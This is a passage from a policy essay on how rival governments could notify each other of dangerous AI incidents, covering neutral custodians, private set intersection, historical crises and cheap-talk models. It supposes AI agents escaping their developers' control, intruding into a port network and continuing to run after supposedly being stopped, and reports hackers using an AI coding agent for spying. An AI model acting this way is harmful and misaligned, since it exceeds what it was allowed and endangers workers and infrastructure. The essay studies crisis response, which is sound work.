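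### The Red Cross and NASA

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners of war and other detainees, speaks to them in private and reports what it finds to the authorities holding them. Governments let it in largely because it does not normally publish these reports. In 1999, the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that it could not make a former ICRC employee testify, because the organisation could not do its work if governments expected its staff to appear as witnesses.

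A neutral body's confidentiality can allow harm to continue. The ICRC had complained privately about the treatment of prisoners in Iraq for months before photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib appeared in 2004. Its policy allows it to speak publicly about serious and repeated violations if private appeals have failed and publicity would help the victims. An AI custodian would need a similar rule in case it discovers that a supposedly stopped agent is still running, and both governments would have to accept that rule beforehand.

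A neutral body with a good reputation can also be hacked. In January 2022, the ICRC discovered that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. They had got in 70 days earlier through a flaw that the ICRC had not patched. A neutral body holding unpublished attack methods would be a far more attractive target.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has a better security record. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, wanted pilots to report mistakes and near misses, but pilots were reluctant to report them to the agency that could take away their licences. The *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains that the FAA asked NASA to act as a neutral intermediary because NASA did research and had no power to regulate or punish anyone. The system opened in April 1976.

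A pilot's name goes on a tear-off strip at the top of the form. Staff may use it to call the pilot with questions, then usually send it back within 72 hours and keep no copy, according to Flying, an aviation magazine. The FAA pays for most of the system, but NASA funds the director's post to keep the management independent (NASA, 2016). The FAA also promises not to use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty, which gives them a selfish reason to report.

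NASA has received more than two million reports. When the total stood at 1.4 million, it reported over 6,000 safety alerts and no breach of a reporter's identity. NASA can act on a single report. Reviewers flag any report that falls into one of seven urgent categories, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, and can send an alert to the FAA or another body.

Removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. A report about a near miss on a runway could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies could have lost control of 700 agents at once. The custodian might have to wait until it had several similar reports and publish only the common cause. NASA also works within one country, where the FAA can promise leniency. An AI custodian couldn't offer a Chinese company similar leniency unless the Chinese government agreed.

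### How UNSCOM came to serve American intelligence

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid much of its weapons work, so the commission needed intelligence from governments. Governments also lent it many of its experts.

In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted material relevant to disarmament and withheld other material. The newspapers said the information had helped the United States choose targets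 for air strikes in December 1998. American officials replied that the same Iraqi services guarded both the weapons and the regime, so listening for information about the weapons would also pick up information about the regime.

A second, more damaging report appeared in the Washington Post in March 1999. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the newspaper found that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas picked up conversations between Iraqi commanders that had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House would not comment directly, and UNSCOM's current and former heads said they had known nothing about it.

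Iraq could no longer trust that the inspectors used their equipment only for the purpose the Security Council had approved. Other governments also lost confidence in UNSCOM, and Russia called for its abolition. Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, but the scandal made it much harder for inspectors to return. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that the Council had dissolved arguably the "most successful inspection regime in disarmament history", according to the inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

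The United States seems to have gained little. A senior intelligence official told Time that the listening had "helped us only moderately", since American agencies were already watching Iraq in many other ways. The official had a reason to play down its value, but even a useful intercept was worth less than the access the inspectors lost.

A panel reporting to the UN Security Council in March 1999 recommended hiring inspectors directly where possible and making the relationship with intelligence agencies "one-way only", so that governments could give the inspectors information but receive none in return. The panel added that governments would probably share more with a body whose security they trusted, which is close to Carnegie and Carson's argument. UNSCOM's successor adopted both reforms. Its head, Hans Blix, admitted that Iraq had a valid reason to fear that inspectors would tell foreign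 agencies where its conventional weapons were (Powell 2004, *Seeking the Truth*).

An AI custodian would face the same temptation. An engineer on loan from B's government who read the developer's logs in A could memorise how the agent worked, and monitoring software supplied by A could copy files from B's port. The custodian should therefore employ its own staff and buy its own equipment, and neither government should get more from it than the agreed answer.

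### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has complained about leaks from the IAEA since at least 2005, when it said that published details could help someone attack its nuclear facilities. In a letter that the IAEA circulated in 2021, Iran complained that confidential reports reached the press before their official release, that more than 1,000 people could read them on a website for member states, and that a former senior official had disclosed confidential information. Iran also objected that the reports gave quantities of nuclear material in grams, when its agreement allowed only broad summaries.

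Some of these complaints concern the member states more than the agency. However well the IAEA protects information, it can't stop the government that supplied it from publishing its own copy. In 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a graph that they said came from Iranian nuclear weapons research. Hibbs concluded from conversations with informed people that the IAEA had probably already seen the document.

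Iran's more serious accusation is that the agency helped Iran's enemies attack the country. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from the Iranian state news agency IRNA, reports the claim that leaked information helped saboteurs. In November 2026, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to the country's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). These accusations remain unproven, and Iran has strong political reasons to make them. Israel and the United States, which bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, also had their own ways of finding targets.

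The IAEA had accused Iran of spying on it only days before those attacks began. *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (Shafaq News, 2025) reports that the agency said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents. If so, the IAEA had failed to protect its files from a country it was inspecting, whether or not Iran's complaints about leaks to others were true.

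The relationship between the agency and Iran has largely broken down. In September 2026, Grossi told the Board that the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for over a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran cited the threat of military attack as its reason for not discussing monitoring, so better confidentiality alone would not bring the inspectors back. But an inspected country that believes its reports may be used to choose targets will want to disclose as little as possible, and B could be just as reluctant to share a list of vulnerable machines in its port.

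In its letter, Iran proposed some sensible changes, including sharing reports only with members of the Board and setting up a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality, as the international chemical weapons inspectorate has done. An AI custodian should have such a commission from the start. It should also record who opens each file, so that it can investigate accusations instead of only denying them.

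### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Mathematical methods can reduce how much the parties need to trust a custodian. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Their method is a zero-knowledge test, which proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The inspector first chooses a reference warhead, for instance from a deployed missile. The owner secretly loads sets of detectors with the reverse of that warhead's neutron image, using high counts where few neutrons would get through and low counts where many would. The inspector randomly picks which set goes behind the reference and which behind the warhead under test. Neutrons that pass through each object add to the counts. If the warheads match, every detector ends at about the same total and the image is blank,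 whereas a fake leaves a visible difference.

An owner could rig one set of detectors to match a fake warhead, but there is an even chance that the inspector would put that set behind the reference warhead, exposing the fraud. The chance of escaping detection ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Researchers later showed that the principle worked on arrangements of metal cubes, though no arms treaty uses it yet. AI incidents have no equivalent of the reference warhead, because nobody can measure a log file to find out whether it is genuine.

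Joint computation on private data would be more useful. Suppose, in an extension of the invented case, that A's agent contacted 5,000 internet addresses around the world. B wants to know whether its other important sites are among them, but won't tell A which sites it considers important. A doesn't want to reveal every other victim. A technique called private set intersection would let B find the matches:

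1. A and B agree on a public rule that turns any address into a number, *h*. They do their arithmetic in a system where raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is impractical.
2. B chooses a secret number, *b*, raises each of its numbers to that power and sends the results, *h^b*, to A.
3. A chooses its own secret number, *a*, raises B's values to that power and returns them in the same order. Each is now *h^(ab)*.
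4. A also turns its own 5,000 addresses into numbers, raises them to the power *a* and sends them to B in a random order.
5. B raises A's values to the power *b*. An address on both lists now produces the same value, *h^(ab)*, in both sets, so B can see which of its sites match.

A learns only how many addresses B checked. B learns which of its sites the agent contacted and how long A's list is, though A could hide the length by adding dummy entries. Sending the numbers from the first step without the secret powers would be unsafe, because the most common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a computer could try them all.

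A match would prove only that A had put the address on its list, not that the agent broke in, that the list was complete or that the intrusion was accidental. B could also add other countries' addresses to find out who else was affected, so A should limit how many addresses it accepts. A custodian could make the result more reliable by confirming that A's list came from the developer's logs, and it wouldn't need to see B's list.

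The arithmetic for a few thousand addresses takes seconds. In an emergency, the delay would come from agreeing on a format and finding software that both sides trust. Cryptography also can't identify what a port manager should unplug. If A already knows that its agent is in B's port, it should tell B.

### Which body could do it for AI

No existing organisation has everything an AI custodian needs. IBBIS, which controls access to the Paraphrase Project's data, has relevant experience but serves researchers, not rival governments. The table compares some other candidates.

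| Candidate | Legal protection | Technical staff | Why both sides might trust it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Strong immunity as an international organisation | Nuclear specialists | The United States and China are both members | Its mandate is nuclear, and its dispute with Iran would follow it |
| ICRC | Immunity in many countries | Few AI specialists | Long record of discretion | A political dispute could endanger its access to prisoners |
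| FIRST, the body of incident response teams | No comparable immunity | Strong in hacking incidents, less so in AI behaviour | Teams from many countries already work together | It has had to follow American export rules |
| A neutral country's emergency team | Its own national law, plus any agreement with A and B | Strong in hacking incidents | Good relations with both sides | Its own intelligence service might look at the files |
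| A new joint office | Whatever the two governments grant it | It could hire AI engineers | Both would choose the staff | It would take time to set up |

Political pressure is a problem for FIRST, which suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022. An organization based in a neutral country may not be neutral either. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to governments around the world. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about this since 1993.

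A small joint office in a neutral country is probably the best long-term choice, because neither government would have to trust a body that the other had shaped alone. Until then, a written agreement could let a neutral emergency team do a few narrow jobs, such as checking whether a developer has stopped an agent. The team should not start by storing attack methods. If it later held the QuayDesk method, A could encrypt the file and leave the key with a different body, so a thief would have to break into both. A would first need to check whether sending the file abroad required an export licence.

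### Whether an intermediary costs too much time

A custodian adds at least one more organisation that has to receive the message, understand it and decide what to do. If B's port had to wait while a committee in Geneva checked A's logs, people could be working under unsafe cranes for days. The delay is a decisive reason not to send the first alert through a custodian, but a much weaker reason not to use one for the tiers that A holds back anyway.

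In the port case, A would send its alert and technical annex directly to B. That same day, A would ask the custodian to confirm that the agent had stopped, and B would act on the alert without waiting for the answer. The custodian could check the logs over the following days and hold the method until the vendor released its fix. To save time, the two governments should agree before an incident on the questions the custodian may answer and the conditions for releasing a file.

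A neutral body could even be faster if direct contact failed, as it did after the Belgrade bombing. If the body had a duty officer on call, it could pass the alert to B's emergency team unchanged, without checking it first.

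## Notifying a state suspected of causing the incident

In the invented port case, A knows that its own agent caused the intrusion. Suppose instead that technicians in A find an unknown AI agent in the network of one of A's ports, taking instructions from a rented server in B. B's intelligence service may have sent the agent, a laboratory in B may have lost control of a test, criminals in any country may have rented the server, or a third country may have routed the attack through B to mislead A. Attribution, a judgement about who caused an incident, can take much longer than the emergency, so A may have to decide whether to contact B before it knows whether B is to blame.

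### The risks of writing and of staying silent

If B is guilty, it will learn from any message that A has found the agent. B's operators could wipe the server, order the agent to erase its traces or switch to a way in that A hasn't noticed. If A also explains how it spotted the agent, they can evade that method next time. If B is innocent, its officials may read the message as an accusation and spend the first day preparing a denial instead of examining the server.

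A can reduce some of these losses. Before it writes to B, its technicians can copy the port's logs and the contents of the affected machines. A can then give B only the server's address, which appears in the port's own traffic, and leave out anything its spies learned inside B. A may still lose the evidence on the server, but it would probably need B's help to get that anyway.

If the suspicion is wrong, staying silent can do more harm than notifying B. A laboratory in B might not know that its agent has escaped, and only B's authorities may be able to make the hosting company disconnect the server. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B ordered the attack. Warning B is still worthwhile if the benefit of an innocent B's help is more than about 2.3 times the damage from alerting a guilty B (0.7 divided by 0.3). Nobody could measure either quantity precisely, but A can strongly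 suspect B and still have good reason to write. A can reduce the damage from alerting a guilty B by saving the evidence first.

Governments have lost control of their own people in a similar way. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. White House officials wondered whether Beijing was testing a new president. Dennis Wilder, who ran the China division of the CIA's analysis branch, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that his analysts blamed the individual pilot and saw no sign of a plan. China has always blamed the American plane.

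A few weeks earlier, Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had sent an attaché to warn the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close. Blair says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) that he never found out whether the warning got beyond the first meeting. Even a justified warning about a rival's own forces can fail if it doesn't reach anyone who can act.

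### The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001

On the morning of the Hainan collision, the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the foreign ministry, which wasn't accepting his calls. The ministry summoned him at about nine that evening and gave him a list of accusations and demands. Michael Green, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, said President Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin without success.

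The silence seems to have come from confusion more than guilt. Blair learned at a later seminar in Beijing that officials in the capital had received five different accounts of the collision from Hainan. Chinese participants confirmed that their government hadn't worked out what to do. Jim Moriarty, an American diplomat, remembers Prueher using his hands to show the foreign ministry why the Chinese version was impossible. Some of the Chinese diplomats looked shocked, and Moriarty suspected they had just realised that their own military had misled them. This was only an impression, but it suggests that B's civilian officials might learn something from A's message that their own colleagues had not told them.

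China's leaders had been just as hard to reach when the United States was plainly at fault. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton sent Jiang a letter on 9 May, according to a chronology by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Clinton also offered to talk by telephone when Jiang was ready, and his spokesman said at a White House briefing that "the ball would be in his court". The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis 'Crucial Test'* reports that China's ambassador later visited the White House to say Jiang was willing to talk. The two presidents spoke on 14 May, six days after the bombing.

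The pattern continued in 2023, when the Chinese defence minister did not take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Wilder says Chinese contacts have told him that their system does not allow "that kind of free play" by leaders in a crisis. A written message to a technical office has a better chance of being acted on, because its staff can start work while their leaders are still deciding what to say. A also shouldn't treat a few hours of silence from B as a confession.

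The Hainan talks made progress only after the Americans stopped arguing about fault. Prueher says the two sides "wasted two days" on it. A visiting China specialist, Ken Lieberthal, then advised him that Beijing would never admit blame, and Prueher got permission to call the event simply a collision. The Americans also had film of the Chinese pilot's earlier risky flying but never published it.

The *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001) that ended the standoff described the full picture as "still unclear". It expressed sorrow for the pilot's death and for the plane's entry into Chinese airspace. China's foreign minister later called it an apology that met all of China's demands, while the Americans maintained they had not apologised. This ambiguity let both governments end the dispute, but the standoff had lasted 11 days, and an AI agent could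 do a great deal of damage in that time.

### The 2016 message to Moscow

The closest precedent for A's problem is the cyber link that the United States and Russia set up in June 2013. According to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), an article on the Electrospaces blog, the two countries agreed to exchange technical information about threats that seemed to come from each other's territory or that one side could mistake for an attack. They sent the messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handle arms control notifications around the clock.

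The United States first used the link on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. The White House later said the message concerned malicious activity against state election systems, according to a New York Times report carried by Election Law Blog. By then Russia had received several other warnings. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted at least five. The head of the CIA had raised the interference with the head of Russia's FSB on 4 August, and President Obama had confronted President Putin in person on 5 September. On 7 October, DHS and ODNI (2016) publicly accused the Russian government of directing the theft of emails from American political organisations. The same day, Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning about economic consequences.

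The message of 31 October came more than three weeks after the public accusation, when Russia had little reason to treat it as a neutral technical inquiry. It reportedly also contained a reminder that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace. One intelligence official told NBC News that the message was "muddled" because it set no clear limit and named no consequences. Electrospaces argued that a political warning did not belong on a link meant for technical facts about intrusions.

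Rice did not consider using the link escalatory. Russian officials had often complained that the Americans were not using official channels, and using the link addressed that complaint. The Senate committee found that each side sent four messages, and that only three of the eight had any substance. The United States sent further technical details. Russia denied any connection to the activity and said it had been a victim of some of it.

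Russian officials describe the exchange differently. *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (The Moscow Times, 2017) quotes Oleg Khramov, a senior security official, who calls the first message "vaguely-worded" and says it repeated media reports. Khramov says that a later request contained specific internet addresses, that Russia answered it fully and that Washington never followed up. In 2018, an official at the FSB's cyber centre offered to publish the correspondence if the United States agreed, according to a later report in The Moscow Times. A suspected state can therefore use a private exchange to present itself as cooperative, especially if the first message contains few facts.

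The warnings may still have had some effect. Rice told the committee that Russia could have done more before the election and apparently decided not to, though she was not sure why. If she was right, the threat of consequences probably mattered more than the technical details, and the September meeting may have mattered more than the link.

### UN and OSCE contact points

A could also ask for help through contact points that governments have named for cyber incidents. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China, has had such a network since its members agreed to it in 2013. The United Nations opened a global directory in May 2024, with separate diplomatic and technical contacts. Participation in both is voluntary, so A would first have to check whether B had named a contact.

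UN guidance from 2021 fits A's situation well. Experts from 25 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that a country affected by a cyber incident should notify the country from which the activity comes. Notifying a country does not in itself imply that it is responsible. The notified country should acknowledge the message, but this does not mean it accepts the claims. Governments have also agreed to a non-binding norm that they should respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks from their territory on another country's critical infrastructure.

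A could cite this guidance in the first sentence of its request to make clear that it was not accusing B. A contact point gives A somewhere to send the request but does not guarantee that B will help. Governments rarely publish such exchanges, so it is hard to tell how often suspected states have helped.

### Anthropic's public accusation in 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) reports that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It did not disclose how it had discovered the campaign or identified the hackers, according to *Anthropic says Chinese hackers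 used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star.

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report and criticised "accusations made without evidence". Beijing may have had no private notice, but he might have said the same if it had. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the American government contacted Beijing beforehand.

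Anthropic needed China's help less than A would. The hackers were using a service that Anthropic ran, so the company could close their accounts itself. Warning Beijing early might also have helped them hide. If they had been running a downloaded model on a server in China, Anthropic could not have switched it off. Keeping the evidence secret protected the company's detection methods but also made the accusation easier for China to dismiss.

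### Five ways to word the message

The table gives invented wordings for the agent in A's port, from the mildest to the most serious.

| Form | Invented wording | What it reveals | Replies it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral report of effects | "An AI agent in our port is taking instructions from this server in your country." | A has found the agent and seen its traffic | An acknowledgement, a correction, or quietly shutting down the server |
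| Question | "Do you know of a lost or stolen system that could explain this?" | A is unsure who is responsible | Yes, no, or a promise to investigate |
| Request for help | "Please disconnect the server and keep a copy of its contents." | A may be unable to stop the agent alone | Help, a refusal, or a request for more details |
| Demand to stop | "Stop this agent by 18:00 or we will respond." | A believes that B controls the agent, and is willing to act | Denial, defiance, or compliance that looks like a confession |
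| Formal accusation | "Your intelligence service carried out this attack." | A's confidence, and some of its evidence if it wants others to believe it | Denial, protest or a counter-accusation, and rarely an admission |

A request for an explanation can become an accusation if the sender states in advance how it will interpret silence. In 2016, after NBC News reported on American plans for a cyberattack, Russia's foreign ministry asked Washington for an explanation. It said that the lack of an official response would indicate "state-sponsored cyber-terrorism in the United States", according to Security Affairs. This made it hard for the American government to say that it needed time or could not discuss secret operations.

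States tend to respond to a formal accusation by formally denying it. When Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over cyberattacks in December 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected the move as "political manipulation" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the UK's Sanctions on Two China-based Companies*, 2025). An accusation can still warn other victims and justify sanctions, but it is a poor way to get a server disconnected within hours.

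A's first message should combine the neutral report with the request for help. An innocent B would know what to do, and a guilty B could stop the agent without admitting anything. Making the port safe is worth letting a guilty government escape blame for a day. A demand makes more sense if B has ignored the request and A has strong evidence that B controls the agent.

### Keeping attribution out of the channel

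Elmgren and Koh would keep accusations out of the American–Chinese channel and use other mechanisms for incidents that are clearly hostile and attributed to a state. Technicians can reply more easily without accusations, because they don't need their government's permission to discuss who is guilty. B also has less reason to close the channel during a political dispute.

It may be unclear in the first hours whether an incident belongs in the channel. In 2016, American agencies took longer than Rice had hoped to reach a confident conclusion about Russia. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, told the Senate committee that on 1 October, almost a month after Obama had confronted Putin, the administration still hadn't decided to blame Russia publicly. Another official, Avril Haines, said they were afraid of having to retract part of an accusation. If A had to rule out a state attack before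 using the channel, it could miss the period when a warning would help most.

The two governments could instead let either side report any dangerous AI incident, but bar messages from naming a culprit. Accusations would go through ambassadors or foreign ministers. Technical messages would continue while people were still in danger, even if A later concluded that B was responsible. If B was guilty, it could exploit this rule to look helpful while finding out what A knew. A would have to limit that risk by choosing carefully which facts to share.

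Bessent described a channel in which each country reports on its own models. That seems to rule out a message to a state suspected of causing an incident, but the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* do not. Negotiators could borrow the 2013 American–Russian wording about threats that appear to come from the other side's territory, which would let A write before it knew who had built the agent.

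In the invented case, A could send this after saving its evidence:

> This is Alert 1, sent on 9 June at 14:00 UTC. An AI agent is active in a port network in Country A and is taking instructions from a server in Country B, at the address below. We don't know who controls the server, and this message is not an accusation. Please disconnect the server, keep a copy of its contents and tell us whether you have seen the same agent. We will write again by 20:00 UTC.

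The alert leaves out when A noticed the agent and anything A learned from outside the port's network. A should block the server's address at the port without waiting for a reply, and prepare for the agent to keep working without instructions. If B disconnects the server without saying anything, A still won't know who sent the agent, but A's technicians will have more time to remove it.

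## Making a warning believable and guarding against misuse

In the invented port case, B's duty officer has read A's alert and must decide whether to disconnect QuayDesk. The alert may be true, a mistake, or a trick to close a competitor's port for a day. Rivals often suspect a trick. When American officials told the Venezuelan government in 2004 about an extremist plot to kill President Hugo Chávez, the government was "suspicious and incredulous", a former American diplomat recalls in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *‘Duty to warn’ guided US advance warning of the Moscow attack* (2024). Putin was just as dismissive in public before the attack on Crocus City Hall.

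### Why a rival discounts a warning

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the recipient can't verify it. How much the recipient should believe depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) show that the sender can tell the whole truth and the recipient can believe it when both sides always want the same response, but that the recipient does just as well by ignoring the message when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

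A and B have partly shared interests. Neither wants a crane to fall on a dock worker, but A would like B to react less strongly than B would if it knew everything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such cases. The sender knows a fact, such as how serious an incident is, and the recipient knows which way the sender is biased. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several broad bands the fact falls into.

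Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. B wants its response to match the severity, while A always wants a response 10 points weaker. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted. If B believed A's exact figures, A would report 60 for an incident of severity 70, so B can't trust them.

A can credibly tell B only whether the severity is above or below 70. B then responds at the middle of the reported band, with either 35 or 85. For an incident of exactly 70, A would like a response of 60, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 70 A prefers the weaker response and above 70 the stronger one, so it reports the band truthfully. If A's bias reached 25 points, B could learn nothing from A's messages.

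Crawford and Sobel also show that messages can carry more information as the two sides' preferences become more similar. This suggests two steps for an incident channel. The channel could use only two or three severity levels, which may carry as much believable information as ten. The governments could also agree that an alert is not an admission of legal liability, which would give A less reason to play an incident down.

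A sender can also make its message costly. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can do this. They can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty, usually from their own public, that they will suffer later if they don't follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

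Fearon wrote about threats and commitments, so the idea needs some adapting for a warning. A could sink a cost by suspending its own tests of the agent during the investigation. It could tie its hands by promising to pay the port's losses if the warning proved false. Only a lying sender would expect to pay, and it would expect a large bill. But the promise would be worth little if B couldn't collect the money.

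Reputation can make A's warning credible while requiring A to give up less. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) describes research on how private messages can change a rival's beliefs even when the sender gives up nothing to send them. The political scientist Anne Sartori, for example, argues that governments have a reason to be honest now because they need others to believe them in later disputes. This works only if B eventually finds out whether A's warning was true and A expects to need B's trust again. A government preparing for war may not care whether its rival believes its next warning.

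### A worked example for the port

B can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, to decide how much the alert should change its mind. All the figures here are invented. Before the alert, B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous intruder is in the port's network. It thinks A would send this warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not, whether by mistake or on purpose. After the alert, B's belief should be:

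(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%

The top of the fraction is the chance that the danger is real and A sends a warning. The bottom is the total chance that A sends a warning, true or false.

Suppose A includes evidence that is hard to fake, and B thinks A could send such a message in only 5 percent of cases where there was no danger. Replacing 0.3 with 0.05 makes B's probability that the danger is real 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 82 percent.

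If B loses 10 by disconnecting QuayDesk and avoids a loss of 20 when the danger is real, disconnecting benefits B on average only when the chance of danger is above 50 percent. B should therefore ignore the bare alert and act on the one with evidence, even if A is honest in both cases. The table shows how the result changes with B's starting belief.

| B's belief before the alert | After a bare alert | After an alert with evidence |
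|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14%: don't act | 49%: don't act |
| 10% | 25%: don't act | 67%: act |
| 20% | 43%: don't act | 82%: act |
| 30% | 56%: act | 89%: act |
| 40% | 67%: act | 92%: act |

An alert without evidence is enough only if B already thought the chance of danger was above 25 percent. With the evidence, a starting estimate of just over 5 percent is enough. Evidence therefore matters most when the recipient had no reason to expect trouble, as is probably usual for a port whose staff have noticed nothing.

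A can also change B's decision by recommending something cheaper. If cutting QuayDesk off from the internet gave the same protection as shutting it down but cost only 5, B would need to be only 25 percent sure, so the bare alert would be enough.

The person who decides may not face the same losses as the port as a whole. A former American intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief argues that officials who act on a false warning suffer visible personal consequences, while the whole institution shares the blame for ignoring a true one. If B's duty officer counts the loss from acting as 15 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 75 percent.

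### Finding evidence that A can afford to share

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the recipient can verify information, so the sender can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A would like its alert to be verifiable in this way. The agent's full record and the developer's monitoring data might convince B that the intrusion was an accident, but they are also what A least wants a rival to read.

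Leaving them out can also make B suspicious, because if B knows A has a fact, it may assume the worst when A withholds it. An agreed template that leaves the same fields blank in every alert reduces this problem.

A government can sometimes use evidence from a source its rival already knows about. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy let his UN ambassador show photographs from the U-2 spy plane. *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* (Harrington, 2022) notes that the Soviet Union already knew about the plane and its capabilities. The United States also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, whose role it kept secret.

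In the port case, the best evidence is already on B's machines. A can tell B's technicians the name and location of a file the agent left behind, and they can look for it. Suppose that after the bare alert, B believes the danger is 43 percent likely to be real. B expects an 80 percent chance of finding the file if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it is not. Finding the file would raise B's belief to about 86 percent, and failing to find it would lower it to about 14 percent.

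B should stay somewhat cautious after a failed search, because the agent may have deleted the file. Finding the file would show that something entered the network, but not that the intrusion was an accident, because A's hackers could have planted it.

### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence about Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction to the UN Security Council, with CIA director George Tenet sitting behind him. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month, but inspectors never found the stockpiles Powell had described. In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) think many people remembered this when Washington and London began warning in late 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine.

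The two governments mostly published their conclusions without the underlying intelligence. They also gave private warnings. In November 2021, CIA director William Burns travelled to Moscow to tell Russia's leaders what the United States understood about Russian military movements.

On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that Russia was preparing to attack within days. He predicted that Russia would invent a pretext, then launch missiles and cyberattacks and advance on targets including Kyiv. Rev's *Sec of State Antony Blinken Addresses Russia-Ukraine Crisis UN Speech Transcript* (2022) shows that he acknowledged doubts about earlier American intelligence, then pointed to the more than 150,000 Russian troops that had gathered "in plain sight".

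Other governments could check the CIA's claims about the troops against commercial satellite photos and phone videos of military equipment. Putin's intentions were much harder to check. French and German intelligence officials knew about the build-up but still doubted that he would order a full invasion. American officials had also suggested dates, such as 16 February, that turned out to be wrong.

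President Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause panic and damage Ukraine's economy, which made him reluctant to act on the warning. Russia used this reluctance to its advantage. According to the United Nations record of an earlier Council meeting, the Russian ambassador rejected "unfounded accusations" and said that Ukraine's own president and defence minister did not see the Russian activity as a threat.

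The American disclosures did not stop the invasion, though they may have helped to unite Ukraine's allies. Harrington cautioned in March 2022 that it was too early to know how much difference the disclosures had made. Similarly, in the port case, B's technicians can confirm that an agent reached the port's machines, but not whether anyone in A intended it.

Harrington also describes a difficulty with any warning about the future. American officials had accused Russia of planning to release a fake video as a pretext for war. If no video appeared, critics could say the intelligence was wrong, while the officials could say exposing the plan had stopped it. Neither side could easily prove its case. A would face the same difficulty if B disconnected QuayDesk and the cranes kept working. A should therefore tell B about traces that already exist as well as harm that may follow.

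### The 1995 Norwegian rocket

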